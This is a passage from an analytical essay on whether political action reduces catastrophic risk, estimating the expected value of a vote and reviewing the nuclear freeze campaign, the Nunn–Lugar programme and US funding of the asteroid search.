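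80,000 Hours' *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?* has a partial answer to the problem of inertia. If budgets are hard to change, the changes that do happen should also last longer. A president who makes a 0.5 percent shift in spending that lasts sixteen years moves as much money as one who makes a 2 percent shift that lasts four. This argument doesn't help if the attempt to change spending fails altogether.

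Voters can also be wrong about which candidate is better. A vote for the worse candidate does as much harm as a vote for the better one does good, so the value of a vote is proportional to the chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong. With a 75 percent chance of being right, a vote is worth half its full value, and at 50 percent it is worth nothing. The table applies these corrections to a swing-state voter's $2.8 million. Nobody has measured the percentages, so they are assumptions chosen to show how the result changes.

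| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spending the winner changes | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Share of the changed money that bears on existential risk | 0.1% | 1% | 2% |
| Chance of backing the better candidate | 55% | 75% | 90% |
| Expected money moved towards reducing existential risk | $2.80 | $280 | $2,240 |

The middle result is about $280, a ten-thousandth of the original $2.8 million, and the figure for an average American voter would be a sixth of that. The middle result is still a good return on an hour if a public dollar spent on these risks does nearly as much good as a private one. But the high result is 800 times the low one, so the table is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for estimating what a vote is worth.

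A president also controls more than money. 80,000 Hours gives the example of two candidates, one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of presiding over a nuclear war and the other with a 1 in 500 chance. If Americans would each pay $1 million to avoid dying in a nuclear war, a swing-state vote for the safer candidate is worth about $25,000 to them collectively.

The same approach works for extinction. Suppose the better president would lower the chance of human extinction by one basis point. A vote with a 1 in 10 million chance of electing that president saves 0.08 of the eight billion people now alive in expectation, or 0.04 if the voter is 75 percent confident of having picked the better candidate. One basis point is a tenth of the reduction in risk that Shulman and Thornley cautiously expected from their $400 billion package, although their figure also includes catastrophes that leave survivors.

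### Working instead of voting

Brennan thinks people who want to help others should spend election day at work and give away what they earn. In an article on the website of the Georgetown Institute for the Study of Markets and Ethics (GISME), he claimed that this would do thousands of times more good than any voter does. He accepted 1 in 10 million as the most optimistic estimate of the chance that one vote in a swing state decides the election. He then compared voting to donating a lottery ticket with a 1 in a billion chance of winning, which is a hundred times lower than that estimate.

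Brennan's advice can be tested against the figure of 0.04 lives for a swing-state vote. Shulman used a cost of about $3,000 per life saved, from the charity evaluator GiveWell. (GiveWell's more recent estimates are somewhat higher, which slightly favours voting.) At $3,000 per life, someone who earns $30 an hour and donates a full day's pay of $240 saves 0.08 lives, twice as many as the vote. But voting usually takes less than a day. An hour's pay saves only 0.01 lives, so a swing-state voter who needs only an hour to vote does more good by voting. For the average voter, who has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, the vote is worth about 0.007 lives, so donating an hour's pay is slightly better. In Washington, DC, donating it does millions of times more good than voting.

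These comparisons depend on the assumed basis point. If the candidates differ by only a hundredth of a basis point, donating a day's pay does 200 times as much good as the swing-state vote. The comparisons also leave out future generations. Someone who counts them would probably donate the day's pay to existential-risk work instead of malaria nets, and nobody has a reliable estimate of what that work costs per life saved.

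Choosing a candidate can take more time than voting, and that time can matter more. 80,000 Hours imagines someone who ignores politics between elections and would have to do a week's work to choose well. At $30 an hour, donating 40 hours of pay would save 0.4 lives, ten times as many as the vote. Someone who follows politics anyway needs no extra time for research. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people in important jobs to feel free to ignore politics, and suggests that anyone short of time ask a well-informed friend with similar values.

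Brennan's other main objection is that voters don't know enough. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA* (2020), he complained that effective altruists measure charities carefully but invent the difference in value between two candidates. He also asked whether, if a vote for a Democrat is like donating $5,000, a vote for a Republican is like stealing it. A defender of voting can accept that if one candidate is much better, votes for the other do real harm, and can account for that harm with the same subtraction of wrong votes from right ones.

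Brennan's complaint about invented numbers is harder to answer. Wiblin argues that most voters know so little that an hour of reading gives a conscientious person an advantage. Barnett is more cautious, and describes an experiment in which most people wanted higher taxes on incomes above $250,000 but then named a rate below the one already in force. *Political Beliefs, Uncertainty, and the Expected Value of Paralysis* (2020) concedes that a precise estimate would take a lot of work, but points out that Brennan would also have to do a lot of work to show that most people have no good reason to prefer either candidate.

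A voter may have good grounds for thinking that one candidate is less likely to start a nuclear war. Knowing which candidate's approach to AI would make extinction less likely is much harder, because experts disagree and the candidates may hardly mention AI. A voter may realistically be only 55 percent confident about that, which would make the vote worth a tenth of what it would be worth if the voter were certain.

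### What it costs to win a vote

The price of extra votes is another check on the large figures, because it limits what a person should sacrifice to vote. If a campaign can bring one more supporter to the polls for $100, someone who stays home and gives the campaign $100 has replaced their own vote. It makes no sense for them to give up thousands of dollars of income to cast their own ballot, even if it carries an expected $2.8 million of federal spending. The price does not limit how much good a vote does, so if a vote is worth $10,000 to society and costs $100 to obtain, each dollar spent on campaigning produces $100 of value.

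Researchers have measured the cost of an extra vote with randomised trials. A campaign visits or phones a random selection of registered voters, and researchers estimate the effect by comparing their turnout with that of the voters who weren't contacted. Shulman relied on *Get Out the Vote*, a review of dozens of such trials by the political scientists Donald Green and Alan Gerber. They found that door-to-door canvassers had to reach about 14 people to produce one extra vote, at a cost of $29 counting the effect on other people. An extra vote cost $38 by phone with volunteer callers and $90 with untrained commercial callers.

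Shulman warned that the true figure could easily be over $1,000. Researchers are more likely to publish trials that worked, and many of the results were weak or inconsistent. An extra voter may also support the other side. If a campaign brings out 1,000 people and 250 of them vote for the opponent, its net gain is only 500 votes, so each costs twice as much as if all 1,000 had voted for its candidate. Persuading someone to switch sides counts double, because it also takes a vote away from the opponent.

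The cost of gaining a vote in a presidential election has probably risen since the early trials. 80,000 Hours reports a range of $30 to $100 from the 2015 edition of *Get Out the Vote*, but considers $100 to $1,000 more typical now, based on a 2020 study of television advertising. In 2020 the presidential campaigns and their allies had about $30 to spend for every voter in the states likely to decide the election. Voters there had already heard from them many times, so one more call made little difference.

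Shulman used a wide range of $50 to $5,000 per vote to work out how much better one presidential candidate would have to be than the other for a campaign donation to do more good than a donation that prevents malaria deaths. If a vote has a 1 in 25 million chance of being decisive and saving a life costs $3,000, the better candidate's victory would have to do as much good as preventing between 400,000 and 40 million deaths. In a world of eight billion people, that is equivalent to lowering the risk of extinction by between 0.5 and 52 basis points. A difference of 0.5 basis points is easy to believe of some pairs of candidates. A difference of 52 is slightly more than the 50 basis points that Shulman and Thornley thought reasonable for their whole $400 billion package, and their figure was for the risk of any global catastrophe, not only extinction.

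Smaller contests can be much cheaper. Joe Biden's campaign had about $3 per voter in the early Democratic primaries of 2020, a tenth of what was available in the deciding states that autumn. Primary voters are also more willing to change their minds, since all the candidates belong to the same party. But for the same reason, the candidates usually differ less, so a donor who cares about existential risk would need to find a primary in which one candidate has unusual plans for it.

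## Nuclear weapons: the freeze campaign and the Nunn–Lugar programme

Past campaigns have results on record, so they give firmer evidence than calculations about a single vote, which depend on guesses about what the winner will do in office. Two American efforts to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons are useful to compare. The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s recruited millions of people, while the Nunn–Lugar programme of 1991 began with a small group of senators, aides, academics and foundation staff.

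### A movement of millions

The freeze was the idea of Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher. As the historian Lawrence Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, American peace groups in 1979 were asking the United States to stop making nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. Forsberg told them that most Americans would support them if they asked both superpowers to stop. She proposed that the two countries halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, with each able to verify that the other had done so. Neither would have to give up weapons it already had, though she hoped deep reductions would follow.

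Forsberg and a colleague planned to win over peace groups, then large interest groups, then the wider public, before taking the issue into elections. Supporters in western Massachusetts went to the ballot sooner, in November 1980, and the freeze won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it. *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (Cortright, 2022) gives the result as 59 percent in favour, in districts that also voted for Ronald Reagan.

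On 12 June 1982, between 750,000 and a million people marched in New York in support of a freeze. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia, and 37 cities and counties, which held about a third of the American electorate. It lost in Arizona and three local contests and won everywhere else. Nukewatch, a campaign group, counted 10.7 million votes in favour out of about 18 million.

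These ballots were advisory, so the campaign still needed Congress. In August 1982 the House of Representatives replaced a freeze resolution with a substitute that Reagan preferred. The substitute passed by 204 votes to 202 (Voteview, House vote 590, 1982), so a single member could have blocked it by switching sides. The Democrats gained seats that November, and on 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. But NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* described it as non-binding and largely symbolic. Reagan's supporters had also added a clause that would cancel any freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time.

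In October 1983 the Republican-controlled Senate voted 58 to 40 to table a freeze amendment, setting it aside without a vote on its merits. The freeze lost again a year later, by 55 to 42, according to Voteview. In November 1984 Reagan won 49 of the 50 states against Walter Mondale, who had endorsed the freeze. The United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze.

Polls in 1983 found that, on average, 72 percent of Americans favoured a nuclear freeze and 20 percent opposed it. This fits Kuperman's view that Congress does not reliably act on a popular idea unless its members fear losing their seats.

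A freeze might also have been worse than what came later. By 1983 the Soviet Union had deployed SS-20 missiles that could reach western Europe, and the American missiles meant to match them had not yet arrived. A freeze would have left the SS-20s in place. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 got rid of both sets of missiles. Supporters could fairly answer that nobody in 1983 could have counted on that treaty, and that the years before it were dangerous.

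### Did the campaign move Reagan?

Wittner argues that the campaign succeeded despite its defeats, because it pushed Reagan towards arms control. *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* draws on interviews with former officials, including Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser. McFarlane told Wittner that the White House saw the freeze as a serious political threat and made "a huge effort" against it. He chaired a group drawn from the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies, and told its members and their deputies to make at least four public appearances each within thirty days. Cortright, reviewing a history of the campaign by Henry Richard Maar, adds that declassified staff memos show the same concern. This is good evidence that officials feared the movement, but they could have feared it without making any concessions.

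Reagan's language changed. In April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Some of his officials had talked about fighting and winning one.

Funding decisions are more persuasive evidence than speeches. The government had planned to build 200 MX missiles, a new long-range weapon, but Congress paid for only 50. Each could carry ten warheads, so the cut kept up to 1,500 warheads from being deployed. McFarlane said that the administration needed political support to get any money, and that this required "an arms control policy worthy of the name". If he was right, public pressure could affect policy through Congress whatever Reagan believed. However, the freeze campaign shares the credit with a separate campaign that spent five years lobbying against the MX.

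Wittner's account of the INF Treaty gives more credit to Europeans. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which neither side would keep intermediate-range missiles in Europe. He later said that the idea came from the politics of western Europe, where huge crowds were protesting against the American missiles. The freeze was still a fairly small movement then, and according to *The SDI, a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement*, the administration was more worried about the European protests until the end of that year. Thomas Graham, an American arms-control official, claimed that the zero option was meant to make the talks fail so that the missiles could be deployed, but other officials denied this.

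If Graham was right, the plan backfired. When the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered a deal on these missiles in 1987, Secretary of State George Shultz thought going back on the American offer would be "political dynamite". Hanson complains that politicians prefer looking helpful to being helpful, but in this case an offer that may have been made for show became hard to withdraw.

Reagan's admirers explain his turn towards negotiation differently. George H. W. Bush, his vice-president and successor, said in 1992 that "we didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd" and credited military strength. The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* defends a version of this view. It cites speeches and broadcasts from the 1970s in which Reagan argued that the Soviet economy could not sustain an arms race and that the United States should seek peace through strength. On this reading, he rebuilt American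 forces first and negotiated once they were strong enough, as he had always intended.

The same article reviews a book by the political scientist Beth Fischer, who thinks Reagan really did change his mind. She places the change between 31 October 1983, when a senior official gave a harsh speech about the Soviet Union, and 16 January 1984, when Reagan gave a conciliatory one. She rejects the explanations that he was preparing for an election or following his advisers, and thinks a series of shocks frightened him. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September, he received a Pentagon briefing on nuclear war, and in November the Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft on higher alert during a NATO exercise. She also counts *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, among the shocks.

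Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *The Turn* (2009), suggests that Reagan's thinking changed because Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer working secretly for Britain, reported that Moscow feared a surprise attack. Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 November 1983 that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Americans ought to reassure them. Krepon admits that he has only indirect evidence for the link to Gordievsky's reports.

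The timing somewhat weakens Wittner's case. The Senate rejected the freeze on 31 October 1983, the day Fischer's ten weeks begin, so Reagan softened just after the campaign's chances in Congress had collapsed. He also kept negotiating after 1984, when he could not run again. Wittner answers that Congress still controlled the money and that allied governments still faced protests at home. Shultz did warn Reagan after the election that Congress would not support important weapons without meaningful negotiations.

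Fischer's explanation may also allow for some influence by the movement. About 100 million people watched *The Day After*, and Cortright credits the freeze campaign with helping to shape the popular culture that the film belonged to. If so, the campaign may have reached Reagan through the film. According to *Nuclear Freeze in a Cold War* (2018), a review of William Knoblauch's book on the period, Knoblauch neither argues that protesters forced Reagan to pursue arms control against his will nor dismisses them as ineffective.

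The treaties also depended on a willing Soviet leader. Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and in February 1987 he told colleagues that a separate deal on medium-range missiles would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". The remark comes from an aide's notes of the meeting, which are better evidence than a later memoir. But Gorbachev had other reasons to want a deal, including the cost of the arms race.

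There is good evidence that public pressure changed what Reagan said and what Congress would fund. It plausibly affected the treaties too, but nobody has a credible estimate of how much. The US Navy kept deploying new Trident missiles throughout the 1990s, so Wittner goes too far when he writes that both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons by the early 1990s.

### Twelve days in November

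By 1991 the main worry had shifted from an arms race to the breakup of the Soviet Union, which had about 27,000 nuclear weapons. Its weapons scientists went unpaid for months at a time, and Iran or North Korea might have hired them.

American foundations had been funding work on nuclear danger for years. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013) traces their role. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, under its president David Hamburg, started a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War in 1983. It paid for research, arranged meetings between American and Soviet experts, and introduced the experts to members of Congress. In 1989 the MacArthur Foundation gave the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, $5 million over five years for related research.

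Nobody involved had planned for a sudden Soviet collapse. In *Case study traits of contributors to a significant policy*, Hamburg recalls telling Gorbachev in 1988 that the Cold War could be over by the turn of the century. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, thought Hamburg might have been a little optimistic.

The law then came together quickly:

- In August 1991, plotters held Gorbachev under house arrest for three days. Nunn met him in Moscow soon afterwards and came home worried about who would control the weapons.
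- That autumn Nunn and Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House, proposed using Pentagon money both for humanitarian aid and for securing Soviet weapons. Polls showed that Americans opposed direct aid, and some senators told Nunn that they couldn't defend the bill in a one-minute sound bite. The two men withdrew it on 13 November.
- On 19 November, Hamburg brought Ashton Carter of Harvard and two other experts to meet Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator. Carter's team had just finished a Carnegie-funded study, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, on how Soviet control of the weapons could break down. After the meeting, Carter and the senators' aides stayed behind to draft a bill.
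- On 21 November, Carter repeated his briefing to 16 senators over breakfast.
- On 25 November, the Senate voted 86 to 8 to add the proposal to another bill. (Carter later dated the vote to 28 November, but that was Thanksgiving Day.)
- On 12 December, President Bush signed the law. The Senate had voted for $500 million, and the final version set aside $400 million of Pentagon money for securing and destroying the weapons.

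Nunn and Lugar called this the most abrupt change in Senate opinion they had experienced. By the time of the new bill, Lugar had joined, giving the effort a Republican sponsor, and the focus had moved from humanitarian aid to weapons. Soskis notes that some accounts nevertheless treat the failed bill as a scientific control, as if only Carter's study had changed. Nunn's and Lugar's aides were also working on a similar scheme before they heard Carter. Researchers have since run experiments on lobbying, but the senators who came to the breakfast were not chosen at random.

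Soviet officials helped persuade the Senate too. Viktor Mikhailov, the deputy minister of atomic energy, told a group of senators in late October that his country needed help to store and dismantle its weapons. One American expert told the researcher Sara Kutchesfahani that none of this would have happened without Russian involvement. But Mikhailov spoke to the senators about three weeks before the first bill failed, so his appeal can't explain the reversal by itself.

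Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed something similar without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. If so, the foundations deserve credit only for speeding up the programme. Congress passed a broader aid law for the former Soviet republics in October 1992, so without the study, a delay of less than a year seems more likely than no programme.

Soskis thinks that even a short delay might have left nuclear material unsecured. That is possible, but the money was slow to arrive. The United States and Russia did not sign the agreement governing the work until June 1992. By then Russia had already withdrawn the short-range weapons, which were among the easiest to steal, from the other republics.

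### What the money bought

By December 2009, according to Lugar, the programme had eliminated 7,514 nuclear warheads, 768 land-based intercontinental missiles, 651 submarine-launched missiles, 155 bombers and 32 nuclear submarines. The last official scorecard, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation dates to 31 May 2013, listed about 7,600 warheads. These warheads were "deactivated", meaning out of service but not necessarily destroyed. Gloria Duffy, who ran the programme in its early years, has said that more than 11,000 warheads were dismantled, apparently using a broader count.

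Congress gave the Pentagon's part of the programme roughly $400 million a year, or about $8 billion over two decades. Divided by 7,600, that is a little over $1 million per warhead. With Duffy's total, it would be about $730,000.

The same money also paid for destroying missiles, submarines and chemical weapons, so both figures overstate the cost per warhead. But they also count many warheads that Russia would have retired anyway, which makes the cost look too low. A treaty signed in July 1991 already required large cuts, and Russia could not afford to maintain everything it had inherited. If two-thirds of the warheads would have been retired without American help, the cost of each warhead retired because of that help rises to about $3.2 million.

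The count of warheads also leaves out some of the most valuable work. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, enough for some twenty bombs. Andy Weber, an American official, had heard about the uranium from local contacts. He went hunting with the director of the factory that held it and gradually won the trust of the people there. Several months later he saw the uranium and arranged its removal. By the end of 1996 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons left. The law did not guarantee these results. In 1992 Russia promised the United States and Britain that it would stop making biological weapons, but a British inspector later wrote that the agreement had "failed dramatically".

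### Objections to the programme

The Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act* (1996) argued that the programme had achieved little and had become a Pentagon bureaucracy. It objected to spending on housing for former Soviet officers and on converting arms factories to civilian work. Delays were a problem in the early years, but the paper appeared before much of the dismantling took place.

A more serious objection is that if the United States pays to cut up an old Russian submarine, Russia can spend what it saves on a new missile. Defenders reply that American contractors did much of the work, so little cash went to the Russian government. That reduces the chance of theft but doesn't answer the objection, since Russia saves the same amount whoever is paid. The objection holds only if Russia would otherwise have paid for the work itself. In the early 1990s it often couldn't even pay its weapons scientists,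 so most of the work probably wouldn't have happened without American money. The objection became stronger after 2000, when oil made Russia much richer.

Russia also withdrew, announcing in 2012 that it would not renew the agreement in its existing form. It accepted a narrower one in 2013 and ended most of the remaining cooperation on nuclear security at the end of 2014. The withdrawal did not restore the destroyed missiles or put the uranium from Kazakhstan back within reach. But fences and alarms need maintenance and guards need training, and American experts can no longer check that this is done.

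Since Russia's invasions of Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, critics have argued that the programme helped leave Ukraine defenceless. Bill Clinton, who as president persuaded Ukraine to give up its nuclear weapons, said in 2023 that he felt terrible about it. Mariana Budjeryn, who has studied the decision for nearly a decade, thinks Ukraine did the right thing and made everyone safer. Ukraine could not afford to maintain the nearly 1,700 weapons on its territory, and most of its politicians wanted to be rid of them. If Ukraine would have disarmed anyway, the programme deserves less credit for the disarmament and less blame for what followed.

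### Mass pressure and insider persuasion

Nunn–Lugar is strong evidence against the futility claim, even if the foundations deserve no credit for it. With little help from the White House, Nunn and Lugar revived a bill that had just failed and won over colleagues who had been afraid to support it. Persuading legislators is political engagement, and here it produced a programme that removed weapons.

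The Nunn–Lugar programme is weak evidence about what a typical person can achieve, since the people who mattered were senators, their aides, a foundation president and a few prominent academics. The freeze is a better test. More than 2.3 million Americans signed its petition. If the campaign deserved all the credit for the 1,500 MX warheads that Congress refused to pay for, that would be one warhead for roughly every 1,500 signatures. If it deserved a quarter of the credit, the figure would be one for every 6,000. That is a respectable result for signing a petition, though the campaign's organisers gave up years of their lives.

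The comparative claim is harder to test. The first $400 million for Nunn–Lugar was eighty times MacArthur's $5 million grant to Brookings, but that grant was one of many made over a decade, most of which did not lead to a law. A fair estimate of the return would have to include them all.

The two efforts may have been partly connected. Carnegie started its programme in 1983, when the freeze campaign was at its height, and its history mentions public discussion of nuclear war as part of the background. Mass alarm may have helped persuade Carnegie to fund the experts whom the Senate needed eight years later.

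Nunn–Lugar also fits Hanson's advice to pull the rope sideways. It moved a little over a tenth of one percent of the defence budget from one military purpose to another, so nobody had to take a side on how large the budget should be. It is also a counterexample to Kuperman's view of Congress, because senators voted for it when polls showed that the public disliked aid to the Soviet Union.

Few campaigns will have the advantages Nunn–Lugar had in 1991. The country that owned the weapons was asking for help. The danger was in the news every day, and Congress was about to adjourn for the year, so senators had to decide quickly. No American industry stood to lose money, and some contractors stood to gain. The bill's main sponsor chaired the committee responsible for defence. A campaign that wants to restrict a profitable industry, or that cannot point to an emergency, is likely to face a much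 longer fight.

Preparation is easier to copy. A former member of the Harvard group told Kutchesfahani that Carter had not gone to the meeting with Nunn to pitch any particular programme. Carter had a study of the problem, and through years of Carnegie meetings he had already met the senators who needed such a study.

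## Asteroids: how Congress came to fund the search

Unlike Nunn and Lugar, the scientists who wanted Congress to pay for an asteroid search had no crisis to point to, since no large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history. Their best evidence was an extinction 66 million years ago.

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel reported that the thin layer of clay marking the end of the dinosaurs contains far more iridium than the rock around it. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but common in asteroids, so they inferred that an asteroid about 10 kilometres across had hit the Earth and thrown up enough dust to block the sunlight. Other scientists disputed this for years, but it made people ask how many such objects were still out there. In 1981 Eugene Shoemaker, a geologist who studied impact craters, led a NASA workshop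 on the danger, but no survey followed.

### From a hypothesis to a goal

In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres wide passed the Earth at less than twice the distance of the Moon, and astronomers noticed it only after it had gone by. The next year the science committee of the House of Representatives asked NASA for two studies, one on finding such objects and one on deflecting or destroying them. George Brown, a California Democrat who became the committee's chairman in 1991, was its most persistent advocate for the search.

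David Morrison, a NASA astronomer, led the study on detection, which produced NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992). At the 1992 rate of discovery, finding nearly all the large asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit would have taken several centuries. NASA proposed a network of telescopes that would do it in about 25 years. According to *An international program to protect the earth from impact catastrophe*, the plan called for six telescopes with mirrors two to three metres wide, to find objects at least a kilometre across. The network was estimated to cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run.

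The study on deflection took place in January 1992 at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. NASA's *Proceedings of the Near-Earth-Object Interception Workshop* covers ways to inspect, deflect or destroy an approaching object. In 1994, the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. They thought this misuse might be more likely than a natural impact for large objects. Their objection does not apply to a search, which can be useful even if no one builds a deflection system in advance.

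Morrison presented the Spaceguard plan to the House in 1993. In *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2002), he recalled "very little recognition or support outside this committee" at the time.

In July 1994, astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter. Shoemaker, his wife Carolyn and David Levy had discovered it, already in pieces, in 1993. The pieces struck over six days, and some left dark marks as wide as the Earth. That week, the House science committee voted to ask NASA for a plan to catalogue, within ten years, all comets and asteroids over a kilometre wide that cross the Earth's orbit. Shoemaker led the group that wrote the plan, NASA's *NEO Survey Workgroup Report*. It included a suggested five-year budget, but NASA did not build the proposed network.

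At a House hearing in May 1998, Carl Pilcher, who ran NASA's exploration of the solar system, committed the agency to finding 90 percent of near-Earth objects over a kilometre wide within ten years. (A near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it close to the Earth's.) The film *Deep Impact* had opened two weeks earlier. Spending on the search rose from about $1 million a year in the mid-1990s to about $3 million.

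This was far less than the Spaceguard network would have cost, but a cheaper method had become available. The Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology fitted sensitive electronic detectors to telescopes that the Air Force had built for tracking satellites, and soon found more asteroids than all other surveys combined. The old forecast was that the search would take several centuries. Detectors were improving anyway, so Congress was not responsible for all of the time saved.

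### What the search found

NASA estimated in 2011 that it had found more than 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide, about three years late. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 of these asteroids and estimates that about 50 remain to be found, which makes the catalogue about 95 percent complete. Astronomers can estimate how many they have missed from how often they observe known ones again. If 95 of the next 100 large asteroids they observe are already in the catalogue, it is probably about 95 percent complete.

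Nicola Fox, NASA's head of science, told Congress in 2025 that the agency knew of no sizable object with a significant risk of hitting the Earth in the next hundred years, according to Starlust's *U.S. lawmakers warn Trump’s NASA budget cut may hinder its ability*. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an asteroid between one and ten kilometres wide hitting the Earth at about 1 in 6,000 in an average century, but about 1 in 120,000 in the next century, because only an undiscovered one could still be a surprise. For asteroids over ten kilometres, the size that killed the dinosaurs, he put the chance at 1 in 1.5 million in an average century and less than 1 in 150 million in the next.

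Comets remain a gap. A known asteroid with a dangerous orbit would usually give decades of warning, but a new comet from the outer solar system would give much less.

### The law without the money

In 2005 Congress set a harder target with the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, which told NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. The California Republican Dana Rohrabacher championed the act, which was named after Brown, who had died in 1999. An object of that size could devastate a region but would not threaten humanity's survival, so the law mainly addressed catastrophic rather than existential risk.

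The Act was part of an authorisation law, which sets goals and permits spending. NASA gets money only through a separate appropriations law, which different committees write. Congress set aside no funding for the new task (Dreier 2019, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*). For the next five years NASA spent under $4 million a year on it, less than it spent on travel for its headquarters staff. In 2007 NASA told Congress that it could not afford to start a new programme.

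Hanson's complaint that politicians want credit for appearing to act fits this episode well. Members of Congress could say they had voted to protect the Earth, and the deadline was fifteen years away.

The money did come later:

| Fiscal year | Planetary defence, $ million | Share of NASA's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | 0.02% |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 0.11% |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 0.23% |
| 2019 | 157 | 0.73% |
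| 2024 | 296.7 | 1.2% |
| 2026 | about 340 | 1.4% |

The figures up to 2019 are Dreier's, and the 2024 figure is from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025). The 2026 total is approximate. It includes $300 million that Congress gave to NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding asteroids, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. The rest comes from a bill that AGU (2025), a society of Earth and space scientists, described before Congress had agreed on a final version. In April 2026 NASA had still not published its spending plan for the year, as the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President’s Budget Request* (2026) noted.

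Dreier, who heads space policy at The Planetary Society, which lobbies for space exploration, asked why funding rose when it did. The case for a search had hardly changed since 2005. A National Research Council report in 2010 helped by showing what larger budgets would buy. But Dreier noticed that the first two big increases came when NASA was changing its plans for astronauts. In 2010 the Obama administration cancelled a return to the Moon and decided to send people to an asteroid instead, so NASA needed to find suitable asteroids. NASA proposed another increase for 2014, when it was planning to tow a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon.

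The third increase paid for DART, a spacecraft built to hit an asteroid and change its path. Congress started funding DART before NASA had formally proposed it, probably, Dreier thinks, because a laboratory in Maryland was running short of planetary missions to manage.

His evidence is mostly timing and the wording of NASA's budget requests. But as an advocate he has little reason to play down the power of good arguments, and his account fits what happened after the two great shocks. The impacts on Jupiter led to a request for a plan and almost no money. In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured more than a thousand people, but the White House had already settled on the increase for 2014. This gives some support to Kuperman's doubt that a frightening event will persuade politicians on its own.

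Spending on planetary defence also kept growing after the reasons for it had lapsed, including NASA's plan to tow an asteroid, which the agency abandoned in 2017.

### NEO Surveyor in 2026

The 2020 deadline passed with well under half the work done. By August 2025 NASA had counted 11,373 objects over 140 metres, with about 14,000 still to find, which made the search 45 percent complete. In February 2026 Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, put it at about 40 percent, according to The Washington Times (2026). Grav (2023) had estimated 38 percent. The figures differ partly because astronomers usually judge an asteroid's size from its brightness, and a large dark asteroid can look as bright as a small pale one.

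NEO Surveyor should help with this, because it will detect the heat that asteroids give off. It will also look closer to the Sun than telescopes on the ground can, from a point about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth. Its supporters spent more than 15 years trying to get it approved. By late 2022, when NASA committed to building it, the estimated cost had doubled from $600 million to $1.2 billion and the launch had been delayed from 2026 to June 2028, according to Gizmodo's *NASA’s Next Asteroid-Hunting Telescope Will Launch Later and Cost More Than Expected*.

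The project has gone better since. NASA (2026) said in May that it was in integration and testing, with launch no earlier than September 2027. The contractor delivered the telescope's large sunshade ahead of schedule that month, and engineers inspected it in July, according to NASA's *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected* (2026). AGU (2026) reported that a congressional committee's bill for 2027 includes another $283.7 million to keep the launch on time. The main survey will last five years, so NASA probably won't reach 90 percent before the mid-2030s.

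The Planetary Society credits tens of thousands of advocates with saving NASA's science programmes from a proposed 47 percent cut in 2026. That may be fair for NASA as a whole, but the White House had already requested $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor. The campaign could have added at most $33.7 million to the asteroid search, the difference between that request and what Congress provided.

### The price of a smaller risk

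The search for large asteroids is one of the few cases where the cost of reducing an existential risk can be estimated. NASA spent very roughly $60 million on the search between 1998 and 2011, not counting the Air Force's contribution. On Ord's figures, the estimated chance of an impact within a century fell from 1.67 basis points to 0.08, which works out to about $38 million per basis point.

However, the search lowered the estimated risk of an impact without changing any asteroid's path. The estimate fell because astronomers learned that the objects they had found were going to miss. If one had been on course to hit, the estimate would have risen to near certainty, and people would have been safer only if they could do something about it.

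A planner deciding in 1998 whether to pay for the search would therefore also have needed to estimate the chance of deflecting an asteroid after decades of warning. If that chance was 50 percent, the search would have lowered the real chance of an impact by half of 1.58 basis points, or 0.79, at a cost of $76 million per basis point. A deflection mission might cost $10 billion, but the chance of needing one was only about 1 in 6,300, so it adds an expected $1.6 million. This is a good argument for searching first and building the means of deflection only if the search finds a threat.

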